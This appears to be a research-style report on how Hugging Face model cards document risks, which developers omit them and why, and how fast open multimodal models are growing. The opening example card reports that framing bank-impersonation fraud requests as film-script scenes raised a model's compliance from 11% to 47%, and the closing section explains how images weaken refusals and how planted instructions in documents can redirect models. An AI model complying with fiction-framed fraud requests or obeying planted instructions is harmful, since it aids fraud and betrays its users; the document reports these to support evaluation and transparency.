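> The model sometimes helps with bank fraud. In March 2026 we sent it 200 requests in English for messages impersonating a bank. It complied with 22 (11%) when we asked directly and 94 (47%) when we presented the same requests as scenes in a film script. Two people judged each answer. We tested the original 16-bit weights without a system prompt. We did not test compressed copies or other languages.

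The first warning would apply to any model that generates text. The operator of a chat service would learn from the second that fictional framing is the main weakness, and could add a filter and repeat the test. The operator would also know that the results might not hold for a compressed copy. The developer gives the number of requests, so a reader can judge the uncertainty. With 200 requests, a measured rate of 11% is consistent with a true rate of roughly 7% to 16%.

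Chae's team propose a template that covers much of this information. It has separate entries for direct requests, reworded requests, role-play, gradual escalation over several turns, and deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards. It also has fields for the size of the test set, the date, and whether a person or a language model judged the answers. Its instructions for derivative models are to repeat the safety tests after any significant change rather than just copy the original card.

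### How much detail cards contain

Two small studies checked the headings of cards and also rated their depth. In *AI Model Cards* (April 2025), Mehraj, Cao and colleagues read 90 cards from four sites, including 50 from Hugging Face. They found that 34 cards mentioned risks, but only 4 included measures to reduce them. Bias came up in 22 cards, and measures against it in 5. Limitations came up more often, in 38.

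The figure of 34 includes misuse, but it doesn't match the paper's separate counts of 13 cards with risks and 15 with misuse, which total at most 28. Whichever count is right, few developers who named a risk explained what to do about it. The team chose cards by popularity, so their sample can't represent the Hub as a whole. Even among these popular cards, five of those from Hugging Face were mostly empty.

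*AI Transparency Atlas* covers 100 model cards from Hugging Face and rates how each card treats a subject as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. About 65% of the cards mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, but often only superficially. Developers described technical matters such as the model's architecture in much more detail. These percentages are rough because the sample is small and the paper explains little about how the team chose it.

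The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, so a reader comparing two models may have to search both cards from top to bottom.

*Atlas* also used three language models to score the model cards and other public documentation of 50 open and closed models. Each model could earn up to four points on each of several safety subjects. Together, the 50 models missed 74% of the available points on deceptive behaviour, 62% on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 58% on child safety. The paper reports no check of the scores against human ratings.

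High scores would not prove that a model is safe either. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting published test results in a common format, cautions that completeness measures how well developers document their tests, not how rigorous the tests are. For example, a developer could report the date, sample size and failure rate of a test that was far too easy.

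## Which models document their risks, and why do the others not?

Developers who report test results or carbon emissions are also more likely to document risks. Audio models and models that score high on a well-known leaderboard have risk sections less often than other models. Individuals make most of the models on the Hub, and many model cards are generated by software or rely on the base model's card. Developers who write cards themselves often find risks hard to measure and doubt that anyone reads about them.

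### Models with test results

Chakraborti and colleagues, who found documented risks for 2.2% of deployable models in June 2024, also studied which features were associated with having a risk section. They limited this analysis to models with released training data and a known number of parameters. The number of models is 7,092 in their results table, 7,902 in the abstract and 7,903 in an earlier version, *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2024), so someone probably swapped two digits.

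The team used logistic regression, which estimates how a feature changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome when the other features stay the same. The outcome was whether the model's card had a completed risk section, and the feature of most interest was whether the card reported test results. The team controlled for:

- the model's size, amount of training data, type of data (such as text, images or audio) and subject area
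- the developer's team size, type of organisation and total number of models
- the repository's age, likes, changes and discussions, and the number of Spaces that used the model
- whether the card reported carbon emissions, and whether the model had an adult-content tag

Models with test results had 149.2% higher odds of having a risk section. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 7% chance means odds of 7 to 93. Raising those odds by 149.2% makes them about 2.5 times as large, or 17.5 to 93, which is a chance of about 16%. The paper calls these models "149.2% more likely" to have a risk section, which a reader could easily mistake for a rise of 149 percentage points.

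The table below converts the main coefficients in the same way. The p-value is the probability of finding an association at least this strong if the feature made no difference. The team counted p-values below 0.01 as significant.

| Feature | Odds multiplied by | A 7% chance becomes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card reports carbon emissions | 8.8 | 40% | below 0.0001 |
| Card reports test results | 2.5 | 16% | below 0.0001 |
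| Larger team (one standard deviation) | 1.2 | 8% | 0.0001 |
| More training data (one standard deviation) | 1.2 | 8% | 0.0002 |
| Audio model | 0.39 | 3% | 0.003 |
| Computer vision model | 2.3 | 15% | 0.014 |
| Medical training data | 0.29 | 2% | 0.035 |
| Multimodal model | 0.28 | 2% | 0.21 |
| Company | 0.81 | 6% | 0.27 |
| Financial training data | 0.84 | 6% | 0.80 |

Models with more likes or more file changes had risk sections more often, while developers with many models wrote them less often. The results for likes and number of models are less certain because they became statistically significant only after the team transformed the variables.

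Calculating emissions was more strongly associated with including a risk section than testing the model was, even though it provides no information about bias or misuse. Testing a model therefore doesn't necessarily lead its developer to document risks. Conscientious developers probably fill in the whole template. Testing may also reveal problems that developers then write down, but a study of existing cards can't separate the two explanations. To do that, researchers would need to have randomly chosen developers test their models, then compare their cards with those of other developers.

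Chakraborti's team found no sign that developers document risks more often for medical or financial models. The estimated odds of documenting risks were 71% lower for medical models. This was not significant at the team's threshold, but would have been at the more common 0.05. For financial models, the estimate was close to no difference.

Probably none of the reinforcement-learning models or models with adult-content tags had a risk section. Their coefficients were extremely negative and their p-values were close to 1, which typically happens in logistic regression when a group has no positive cases.

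All these results come from an unusual sample, since most developers on the Hub don't release their training data. The features also explained only a small part of the variation in risk documentation between models (R² = 0.115).

### High scorers on the leaderboard

The team's second regression covered the 789 models from this sample that had entered the Open LLM Leaderboard, 8.7% of which documented risks. Hugging Face ran this edition of the leaderboard from May 2023 to June 2024 and ranked language models by their average score on six tests, including school science, common-sense reasoning and mathematics. The team used similar controls and added the number of times a developer had submitted the model, the numerical precision of the tested version, and whether the community had flagged the entry for malpractice.

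Models with higher scores were less likely to document risks. Each standard deviation increase in score was associated with 53.4% lower odds, which would lower an 8.7% chance to about 4.3%. Companies had 81% lower odds than the baseline group, which appears to be individuals, although the two had not differed significantly in the larger sample. Larger teams were again more likely to document risks, and developers with many models were again less likely to.

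Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that competition is part of the reason. A leaderboard rewards only accuracy, and a high score may convince a developer that further tests are unnecessary. Another possible explanation is that many high scorers were quick fine-tunes of a strong base model, and their developers expected readers to consult the base model's card. The team controlled for size and age but not for whether a model was derived from another.

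The exact figure of 53.4% is uncertain because only about 69 of these models had a risk section, while the regression had 24 features. That is about three positive cases per feature, and a common rule of thumb is at least ten. The direction of the result is more credible than its size. The result also covers only language models from a leaderboard that closed in 2024, and only about a ninth of the 7,173 that completed all six tests.

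### Do multimodal models have worse documentation?

There is no good evidence that multimodal models as a whole have worse documentation than others. In the first regression, their estimated odds of having a risk section were 72% lower, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.21). The coefficient and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from 96% lower odds to about twice the odds, which is compatible with multimodal models doing much worse, about the same, or better. The interval is probably so wide because the sample contained few multimodal models.

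The categories also overlapped, so a model that reads images and text could count as both multimodal and computer vision. The multimodal coefficient alone doesn't describe such a model, because the computer vision coefficient, which was positive, also applies to it.

Audio models had significantly lower odds of documenting their risks, by 61%. Chakraborti's team doesn't explain why, but many of these models may have been routine fine-tunes of speech recognisers. For *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation*, Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024) collected data on 760,460 models in July 2024, and 1,469 of them named whisper-small, an OpenAI speech recogniser, as their base model. Two versions of Common Voice, a collection of recorded speech, were among the ten datasets that developers named most often. If fine-tuned speech recognisers made up most of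 the audio group, the result is weak evidence about models that clone voices.

Later data from Erfan and colleagues include far more multimodal models. Of those that take images as input, 21% had a safety-risk field, compared with only 7% of those that generate images. The rate was 4% for image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, and 13% for text classifiers.

Within each task, these averages combine two very different groups of models. The next table compares those that linked to a research paper and named a training dataset with those that did neither.

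| Task tag | Models with both | Share with a safety-risk field | Models with neither | Share with a safety-risk field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-generation | 4,653 | 26.4% | 48,623 | 4.8% |
| image-text-to-text | 412 | 47.3% | 1,686 | 11.4% |
| text-to-image | 104 | 53.8% | 1,214 | 1.6% |
| text-classification | 266 | 22.2% | 457 | 3.3% |
| image-classification | 740 | 4.1% | 141 | 2.1% |

Image generators have both the highest and the lowest rates of safety-risk fields in the table. The highest rate is among those with a paper and a named dataset, but nearly three quarters of image generators have neither. If image generators had the same mix of papers and datasets as image readers, about 13% would have a safety-risk field instead of 7%. The difference in mix therefore explains a little over a third of the gap between the two types of model. The rest of the gap remains between models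 with similar documentation.

Many of the image generators without a paper are probably small modifications of well-known models. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most direct derivatives of any model in the dataset behind *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*.

The task table has no rows for audio or video, so it can't confirm the result for audio models or show how often video generators document risks.

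### Model families and file formats

Erfan and colleagues examined families and formats only for the 269 models that tied for the most complete records, with a score of 68.7 out of 100. Many came from well-known language model families, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and IBM's Granite. A large share were in GGUF, the format for running models on personal computers, and many of these were conversions that other people had uploaded.

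This doesn't show that these families document risks better than others. Large families have more models, so they would supply many of the top scorers even if their average were no better. The study gives no rates by family. Licences, links and technical settings also raise the score. A converted model can score well even if its uploader only copied the original's details and never tested the conversion.

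Batches of similar model cards can also distort the results for a group. Among 2,216 models with a dataset and a paper but no licence, 83.6% had a limitations field but only 6.7% had a safety-risk field. For licensed models that also had both, the shares were 37.0% and 28.6%. One or more developers probably caused the difference by uploading many unlicensed models with nearly the same card text.

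### Why developers leave risks out

Individuals made about 400,000 (87.57%) of the 456,545 deployable models in Chakraborti's study. The team reports that 86.34% received no pull requests, which are changes that other people propose. Hugging Face's guidance for model cards divides the work among a developer, someone with expertise in social effects, and a manager, so a person working alone has to do all three jobs. In a 2022 Hugging Face study that Chakraborti's team cites, respondents described the risk section as the longest and hardest part of the card.

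Working alone may do more than being an amateur to explain why individuals often don't document risks. In the larger regression, larger teams were significantly more likely to document risks, but companies and universities were not significantly more likely than individuals to do so once team size and the other features were held constant.

For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers in the United States and the European Union who had documented generative models on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub. Some worked for companies or universities, and others worked independently. Several had models with more than 1,000 downloads a month.

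Some developers doubted that anyone wanted the information. One had written at length about ethical considerations but never received a comment on the section about bias and limitations. Another, who makes models for creative writing, said that users skip the model card and ask for advice on the chat platform Discord.

Other developers thought the risks were too hard to measure. One tested his image-reading model for bias with FairFace, a standard set of photographs, because the test was easy to run and other developers had used it. He didn't test how often the model made things up, partly because he rarely saw companies report such results. Another interviewee said he would document whatever was easiest to quantify, and considered bias and toxicity "way too hard". Tang and colleagues point out that researchers have ways to measure both, so some developers may be giving up on tests they could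 run.

Commercial interests also discouraged developers from documenting risks. One interviewee asked "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". A developer at a start-up said that the company could technically measure bias or false statements, but was putting efficiency first because it was easier to market. These answers fit the leaderboard result, although they come from only a few people. Legal worries mainly affected what developers disclosed about training data. One developer gave few details because some of the data was under copyright.

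Many developers also lack the expertise to document risks. At the company that ran the FairFace test, an ethics team helped with the model card's section on bias and risks and tried to provoke the model into offensive answers. The developers wrote every other section themselves. A researcher in an academic group without such help said that people who build models "don't really know where to start". In its card, the group could give only a general warning that models make things up.

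Finally, some developers thought documenting risks was somebody else's job. One knew his model might treat men and women differently but saw no need to report it, because the training data was public and others could check. The start-up's documentation told users to repeat the tests for their own application. That is sensible advice, but nobody does the testing if the maker of the base model, the person who fine-tunes it and the company that uses it all expect another to do it.

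Some readers may care about risk documentation after all. Rao and colleagues asked 16 AI developers to decide whether to use a particular model in a chatbot that helps filter job applicants. The developers wanted the model's card to give concrete examples of uses, the risks of each and ways to reduce those risks. But this was a high-stakes use, and someone choosing a model to write stories has less reason to care. Readers may also ignore risk sections because most are too vague to help.

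The interviews show what kinds of reasons developers have, but 17 people are too few to show how common each reason is. Everyone in the study had documented at least one model, so their answers can't explain why other people upload models with no card.

### Cards written by software

Many model cards don't describe risks because a program wrote them. Some tools, such as AutoTrain (Hugging Face's service for training models with little or no code), create a card when they upload a model. These tools can record the training settings, but they have no information about who will use the model or what could go wrong, so they leave placeholder text in those sections.

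*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically" in the cards of about 30% of derivative models in 2025. The phrases appeared on fine-tunes and adapters but not on merges or quantized models, which suggests they come from particular training tools. The true share of cards written by software could be higher, because programs don't have to label the text they write.

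Large companies also publish such bare cards. In July 2024, Stalnaker and colleagues found that the card of clip-vit-large-patch14-336, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, contained little except training settings and software versions. The model had 5.8 million downloads. They also found two Microsoft models whose cards Hugging Face's staff had written because Microsoft had not.

### Derivative models and missing lineage

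Developers of derivative models can save work by relying on the base model's card. Some copy its text and add to it. *Anatomy* found that the average fine-tune's card was about 5,000 characters shorter than its parent's, or roughly half as long. A short card may be enough if it links to a good parent card and the original warnings still apply.

A parent model's card often doesn't fully apply to its fine-tunes. In the same dataset, 23% of fine-tunes had a different task tag from their parent, so the parent's card may describe the wrong use. The licence changed in 15% of cases, usually to a more permissive one. For example, Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on its terms. When developers replaced it, they most often chose Apache or MIT, neither of which contains those limits. Tang and colleagues also cite an industry study in which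 some fine-tuned versions were 21 times more likely than the original to produce toxic content.

Readers also need to know which model was the original. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) notes that not all cards clearly name their base model. Stalnaker and colleagues measured the problem in July 2024 by mapping every declared link between models:

- 117,245 of the 760,460 models (15.4%) named a base model.
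- 75,516 (9.9%) named a training dataset.
- 635,966 models (83.5% of those on the map) had no recorded link to any other model.

Developers declare a parent model for 15.4% of models. Some of the rest have no parent because they were trained from scratch, but nobody knows how many have one that wasn't declared. The figure for datasets is clearer evidence of missing information, since nearly every model learns from data. Some developers may name the data in the text of the card or in a paper, but search filters and automated checks would miss it there.

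Even a declared link can lead nowhere. Developers usually identify a base model by its name, which can change, instead of its permanent identification number. The team found:

- 16,477 references that gave a model's name without its owner. One such name, "roberta-base", belonged to a popular Meta model and 39 others.
- 2,501 references to base models that the team couldn't find on the Hub. Their owners may have deleted, renamed or hidden them, or the uploader may have made a typing error.
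- 675 models that named themselves as their own base model.

The Hub also had no standard way to record whether a derivative was a fine-tune, a compressed copy or something else. It has since added a field for this, but developers still have to fill it in correctly.

Where the links do work, a reader may have to follow several. Stalnaker's team traced 53,151 chains from an original model to a final derivative. The median chain had four models and the longest had 40. In more than four fifths of the chains, the owner of the last model had made none of the others. Unless the different people who upload the derivatives each repeat a warning about the original, the reader has to go back through their cards to find it.

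*Anatomy* found that nearly all models with a recorded parent or derivative have a card, while missing cards are much more common among models with no recorded relatives. This may not mean that derivatives are better documented, because developers name the base model in the card's header, so a derivative without a card usually has no recorded parent. Some of the models with no recorded relatives are probably derivatives whose developers never named the base model.

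### Are most undocumented models just experiments?

Many undocumented models are experiments that nobody else uses, so the share of repositories without a risk section overstates the harm. In July 2024 the most common model name on the Hub was "ppo-LunarLander-v2", which 5,660 models shared. It refers to a simple game in which a program learns to land a spacecraft. Another 3,900 models were called "test" and 1,727 "my_awesome_model". The ten most common names accounted for about 27,000 models, or 3.6% of the total. Stalnaker and colleagues think many of these are practice projects, and there must be many more with less obvious names.

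Data on use also support this view. Only 5.46% of the deployable models in Chakraborti's study were used in any other application. *Learning From the Best* covers 967,002 repositories that were at least six months old in February 2026 and held at least 300 megabytes of files, which excludes many empty or tiny ones. Two or more likes had been given to 66,909 of these (6.9%). Likes are a poor measure of use, but the low share still suggests that most models attract little interest.

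A practice model that lands a simulated spacecraft doesn't need a section on misuse. Writing one would waste the developer's time and improve the documentation statistics without protecting anybody.

However, most of the more frequently downloaded models also lack risk documentation. Erfan's team considered only models with more than 100 downloads, and their tool found no safety-risk field for 88,385 of the 97,940. If the share of models on the whole Hub that document their risks has stayed near the 1.3% of July 2024, excluding rarely downloaded models reduces the number that don't from about 2.9 million to about 88,000.

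Even 88,000 is probably too high as a count of harmful omissions. The tool may have missed some warnings, some of the models are compressed copies of originals with good cards, and others do tasks with little potential for harm. But the threshold also excludes new models that people have just begun to download and rarely downloaded models built for a harmful purpose. For a better estimate, researchers would need to check a sample of the 88,385 models by hand, follow the links to their base models, and judge which ones could do serious harm.

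## How fast are open multimodal models growing?

People are downloading more open multimodal models, but the rate of growth depends on which models count as multimodal. In the best study of downloads, general-purpose multimodal models rose from 1.3% of downloads in 2024 to 3.3% in 2025. With image generators and audio models included, the share was about 39% in both 2023 and 2025. The evidence on the number of multimodal repositories is much weaker.

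### Three measures of growth

"Growth" can mean an increase in the number of multimodal repositories, in their share of new models, or in their share of downloads. These measures don't always rise together. The Hub grew by about 22% in the first seven months of 2026, so a category that grew by 15% would have gained many models but made up a smaller share of the Hub. A category can also gain downloads without gaining many models if one release becomes very popular.

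Downloads are the best documented of the three because *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers more than five years of them and classifies the most popular models by hand.

### How Longpre and colleagues measured downloads

The team included Hugging Face staff and worked from the company's internal logs for June 2020 to August 2025. To reduce the effect of automated downloads, the team filtered the raw numbers:

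- They counted at most one download per user per model per day.
- They dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This left 851,000 of the 1.88 million models then on the Hub, with 97.6% of all downloads.
- For many results, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time.

The third filter uses a one-year limit to deal with old models that software loads automatically. For example, the automated tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, download OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses. A revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* also tests a six-month limit and no limit. Without a limit, older models that analyse text and images have much more weight. The caption to the table of yearly shares doesn't mention the one-year limit, so those shares may include downloads of old models.

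The Hub's metadata often omits the types of input and output a model handles, so the team paid trained annotators to label them. The sample covered the 200 most-downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, a total of 2,875 different models that accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. The annotators read each model's card and, where necessary, its paper or code. A researcher then checked about 10% of the labels and found that every field was at least 90% accurate.

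Hugging Face's March 2026 report attributes the same 49.6% of downloads to the top 200 models. This is probably a mix-up between the weekly cut-off of 200 and the size of the whole sample. If so, nearly half of all downloads went to 2,875 models, and downloads are less concentrated than the report suggests.

The figures on multimodal models come from this hand-labelled sample. They describe downloads among popular models and, according to the revised version of the study, should not be treated as shares of all repositories.

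### What "3.4×" means

The study's abstract reports "rapid growth in multimodal generation (3.4×)". This category includes models that take in images or sound as well as text but reply only in text, such as Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal.

Multimodal generation made up 0.0% of downloads up to 2022, 0.8% in 2023, 1.3% in 2024 and 3.3% in the first eight months of 2025. The 3.4× figure compares 2025 with the average of about 1% for all earlier years pooled together, including a long period when such models hardly existed. Compared with 2024 alone, the share rose about 2.5-fold.

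Video generation also has a multiplier of 3.4×. Its share slightly more than doubled, from 0.8% in 2024 to 1.8% in 2025.

Both increases are large in relative terms but small as a share of all downloads. Text generation grew only 1.7-fold by the same pooled comparison but gained about 8 percentage points, while multimodal generation gained about 2. Longpre and colleagues call the time since late 2024 the "Sino-Multimodal Period", but multimodal generation models made up about 3% of downloads in 2025.

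A few popular releases can also shift the shares of such small categories. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, one repackaged copy of Wan 2.1, an Alibaba video generator, received 1.2% of downloads. The 1.8% for video generation is a percentage of a different total, but the comparison suggests that one model family accounted for much of the rise.

### A broader definition of multimodal

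Text-to-image models are multimodal in the ordinary sense, but the study puts them in a separate category. Each download belongs to only one category, so the categories can be added together. In the table below, the 2023 figure for audio, video and tabular models is the remainder after subtracting the other categories. Tabular models, which work with tables of data, made up only 0.1% of downloads in 2025.

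| Type of model | Share of downloads, 2023 | Share of downloads, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Image generation | 27.9% | 23.0% |
| Audio, video and tabular | 7.8% | 11.1% |
| Multimodal generation | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Multimodal embedding | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Image embedding and classification | 14.8% | 6.6% |
| Text generation | 11.0% | 20.3% |
| Text embedding and classification | 28.5% | 22.9% |
| Undocumented | 7.1% | 10.6% |

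An embedding model turns its input into a list of numbers that software can compare, for example to find pictures that match a search phrase.

The first four rows add up to about 39% in both years because image generators lost about as much share as multimodal, audio and video models gained. With image embedding and classification included, the total fell from about 53% to 46%. These totals are upper estimates because some of the models, such as those that turn one image into another, aren't strictly multimodal.

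The big increase came earlier. Up to 2022, the same four categories had about 2% of downloads. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, and thousands of hobbyists began making their own versions. Models that use diffusion, its method of producing an image by gradually removing noise, rose from 0.1% of downloads to 20% in 2023.

Open models that work with images have been popular since 2023. General-purpose models that can read a picture and discuss it have become more common only recently, and by August 2025 they still had a small share.

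The last row of the table shows another difficulty in measuring growth. The annotators could not establish what the model takes in or produces for 10.6% of downloads in 2025, up from 1.9% in the years up to 2022. The 2025 figure is more than three times the 3.3% share of multimodal generation. If a third of those downloads were of general-purpose multimodal models, the true share for 2025 would be nearly 7%.

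Repositories that bundle assorted files may be part of the reason. The ten most popular repositories in the study's all-time ranking include "fav_models", "misc" and "dependencies", all three from individual users.

### Training data in the same period

While multimodal models gained users, developers disclosed less about training data. The annotators checked whether each model's card or paper named its datasets and whether those datasets were publicly available. The third row below is again the remainder.

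| Training data | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named and publicly available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Named but not available | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Described only in general terms | 8.8% | 16.9% | 12.7% | 14.2% |
| Not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

Models with available training data fell from 79.3% to 39.8% of downloads (the paper's text gives 39%). In 2025, for the first time, models with no disclosed information about their training data had more downloads than models with public training data.

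The labelling rules account for some of this change. For a derivative model, the annotators considered only the data its maker had added. Someone who compresses a model usually adds no data, so the copy counts as "not disclosed" even if the original's data is public. Quantized (compressed) models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025, a gain of 8.4 percentage points. The "not disclosed" share rose by 11.5 points in the same year, so compressed copies could explain a large part of that rise.

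Quantized models can't explain most of the longer decline in disclosure, because they made up only 12% of downloads in 2025, while the "not disclosed" share has risen by 33 percentage points since the period up to 2022. Mozilla's check of sixteen releases showed that many well-known base models also disclose little.

The study reports data disclosure and modality separately, so its yearly shares don't show whether developers disclose less about the data for multimodal models than for text models of the same age. This evidence is therefore not enough to attribute the decline to multimodal models.

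Downloads also shifted towards models with no documented licence, which accounted for 17.3% of the total up to 2022 and 31.2% in 2025. In the paper's table, the share of licences allowing open use rose slightly from 54.1% in 2023 to 55.1% in 2025, although the text says they are in steep decline. A caption says that licences with acceptable use policies are replacing them, but the share of those licences fell from 14.5% to 9.7% between the same years.

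### How many multimodal repositories are there?

The major surveys of the Hub don't give yearly figures for the main task tags. The site's own list gives only the current total. Hugging Face's March report has yearly figures for robotics datasets but none for models that read images, generate images or produce speech. 凤凰网's summary of the company's November report ranks some task categories but doesn't give their sizes.

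Researchers could build a rough series themselves by grouping today's models by tag and creation date, which the Hub has recorded since 2022. The series would leave out models their owners have deleted, and it would use today's tags even for models that had a different tag or none when they were new.

Snapshots of part of the Hub give only a rough idea of this growth. A blog post by the software vendor MoClaw reports that text generation was the most common tag among the 1,000 most-downloaded models in 2026, appearing on 222. The other 778 had other tags or none, but many of them only analyse text.

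A count of multimodal models could leave out those tagged "robotics". Robot models often combine camera images with written instructions or readings from the robot's joints, and they produce movements, so many are multimodal. According to 凤凰网, robotics ranked 40th among about 50 categories of model in 2022 but second in 2026, behind only text generation. If the ranking is right, robotics has more models than any tag usually associated with multimodal models, including image-text-to-text and text-to-image.

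The number of robotics datasets has grown along with the models. Hugging Face counted 1,145 in 2024 and 26,991 in 2025. The 2025 count was about five times that for text generation, the next largest category.

For the share of new models, the available evidence covers only prominent releases. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists fifteen notable ones from between 16 June and 14 July 2026. At least six of these take in or produce images, sound or video:

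- Inkling, a very large model from the American company Thinking Machines, accepts text, images and audio.
- Baidu's Unlimited-OCR and a smaller rival, OvisOCR2, convert pictures of documents into text.
- MOSS-VL-Realtime answers questions about a video while it is still playing.
- Nvidia's Audex understands and produces speech.
- Gepard reads text aloud as it arrives.

Unlimited-OCR was the most downloaded of the fifteen models, with 1.85 million of their 4.3 million downloads in 30 days. Whoever compiled the list chose models that seemed interesting, which favors new kinds of models over fine-tunes of old ones. A random sample of that month's uploads would probably contain a much lower share of new kinds.

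### The trending list in October 2026

In late October 2026, models that take images as input and output text were among the most popular on the Hub. The table below groups the top thirty models on Hugging Face's trending list by tag.

| Task tag | Models | Downloads in the previous 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| text-generation | 12 | 1.8 million |
| image-text-to-text | 7 | 13.0 million |
| text-to-image or image-to-image | 3 | 3.0 million |
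| image-to-video | 1 | 2.2 million |
| mask-generation (marks out objects in images) | 1 | 1.9 million |
| text-to-speech | 1 | 27,000 |
| other tags | 3 | 0.3 million |
| no tag | 2 | 3.1 million |

Text generation had the most models, but models tagged image-text-to-text had seven times as many downloads. They made up 23% of the entries and 51% of the downloads. Most of those downloads were of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B (7.5 million) and the larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (3.6 million).

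These percentages aren't comparable with the 3.3% from 2025, because the trending list favours models attracting attention now, while the study included older models that had stayed popular. The Hub's public counts are also less strict than the study's.

Qwen3.8-27B is popular for a model of its kind, but the Hub's most-used models are downloaded far more. The small text model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 averaged about 220 million downloads a month in the first seven months of 2026, 29 times as many as Qwen3.8-27B. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), models with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads of models whose size is known. Most general-purpose multimodal models are larger than that.

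*The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks the adoption of open language models using a selected group of them rather than totals for the whole Hub, because small classifiers can dominate download counts while having little effect on technical progress. A multimodal model could replace every competing chatbot and still account for only a tiny share of all downloads.

### How tags and copies distort a count

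The trending list also shows how much task tags can distort a count. It includes DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and three modified copies. The original is tagged image-text-to-text, but two of the copies are tagged text-generation. Those two received 1.4 million of the 1.8 million downloads in the text-generation row. If they can still read images, a count of image-text-to-text models by tag misses most of the model's use.

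Both copies are in GGUF, a format that usually keeps the part of the model that handles images in a separate file. The person who converts the model may leave that file out, so a reader would have to check the list of files to see whether it is included.

Missing tags can also hide popular models from searches. The most downloaded multimodal model on the list after Qwen's pair was a version of the image generator MOSS-Image. It had 3.1 million downloads but no tag, so a search for text-to-image models would not have found it.

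Between 11 and 16 of the thirty models were multimodal or worked with images, depending on how one treats five of them. Eleven have a tag that combines two kinds of data. Of the other five, two have tags for turning one image into another or marking out objects, one is the untagged version of MOSS-Image, and two are the DeepSeek copies with the text tag.

Copies can also inflate a count. The seven entries with the image-text-to-text tag come from only five original models, because one is a copy of Qwen3.8-27B and another is a copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The difference would be much larger across the whole Hub, where a popular model can have thousands of derivatives.

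A change in one developer's products can therefore look like a change in what everyone is building. At the daily rate that Constellation Research quotes, people upload roughly 66,000 to 77,000 Qwen derivatives a year. When Qwen's main models handled only text, most derivatives would have had the text-generation tag. If the main models now read images and their derivatives inherit a multimodal tag, tens of thousands more repositories a year could count as multimodal, though many of their makers may have trained them only on text.

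凤凰网 reports that software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories in September 2026. An agent can upload ten versions of a model as easily as one, so these automatic uploads also make the number of repositories a less reliable measure of how many people are working on something than it used to be.

Hand labelling avoids some of these errors but introduces others. Longpre and colleagues' project labels one compressed copy of Google's Gemma 3 12B as a text model and another as multimodal. It labels Janus-Pro-1B, a DeepSeek model that can both describe and generate images, as multimodal embedding. An accuracy of 90% is good enough for large categories, but in a category with 3% of downloads, mislabelling a few popular models could noticeably change the result.

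In May 2026 Hugging Face (2026) added a "Base only" switch to its model list, which hides fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized copies. Using it with a task tag would give a better idea of how many different multimodal models exist. But it can hide only the derivatives that the site recognises, and many uploaders never name the base model.

### Why image input is becoming standard

Developers used to release separate models for text and for images, but many now build image input into their main model. For example, Qwen's third generation had separate collections on the Hub for vision (Qwen3-VL), speech recognition (Qwen3-ASR), speech production (Qwen3-TTS) and mixed input (Qwen3-Omni), while Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 each have a single collection. Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model, is tagged image-text-to-text.

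The next generation will probably continue this trend. Willison (2026) reports in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that Qwen describes the model as multimodal and as an early preview of Qwen4's design.

Adding image input to a language model is fairly simple. A component called an image encoder converts the picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers like those the model already uses to represent words. The language model then processes the picture and the text together. The encoder is usually much smaller than the language model, so it adds little to the cost of running the system. The developer also needs to maintain and promote only one main model, instead of one for text and another for text and images.

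Demand for models that can interpret images is also clear. Businesses have large numbers of scanned forms, invoices and charts, which may explain why a document reader was the most downloaded release in Hugging Face's four-week list. AI agents that operate a computer need to understand what is on the screen.

A model that accepts images as input can't necessarily generate them. Generating images, sound or video usually requires a different architecture and much more computation, and most of the general-purpose models on the trending list can't do it. Separate models, such as LTX-2.5 for video and drama-3 for speech, still do nearly all of this work.

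As image input becomes standard, the image-text-to-text tag will be a weaker indicator of how people use a model. Willison tested Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with a text prompt to draw pelicans on bicycles, which the model does by writing code. Someone who runs Qwen3.8-27B only to write software adds to the same download count as someone who uses it to read medical scans. Researchers would need data from the companies and programs that run these models to find out how many people give them images, because the Hub records only downloads.

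## What safety problems do open multimodal models raise?

Open models that read images sometimes give dangerous advice or obey instructions a stranger has planted in a document or web page. Open models that generate images and video are the best-documented tools for making sexual pictures of real people, including children, without their consent. Fraudsters also clone voices, but the evidence rarely shows whether they use open models or commercial services. Better model cards can help honest users avoid mistakes but won't stop people who intend harm.

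### Why an image can weaken a refusal

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples, many of which contain only text. The model receives images as vectors from an image encoder rather than as text, so a photograph of a dangerous object may not trigger the refusal that the object's name would. The same applies to speech when a model processes the sound directly instead of a transcript. The further training that teaches a text model to read images can also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

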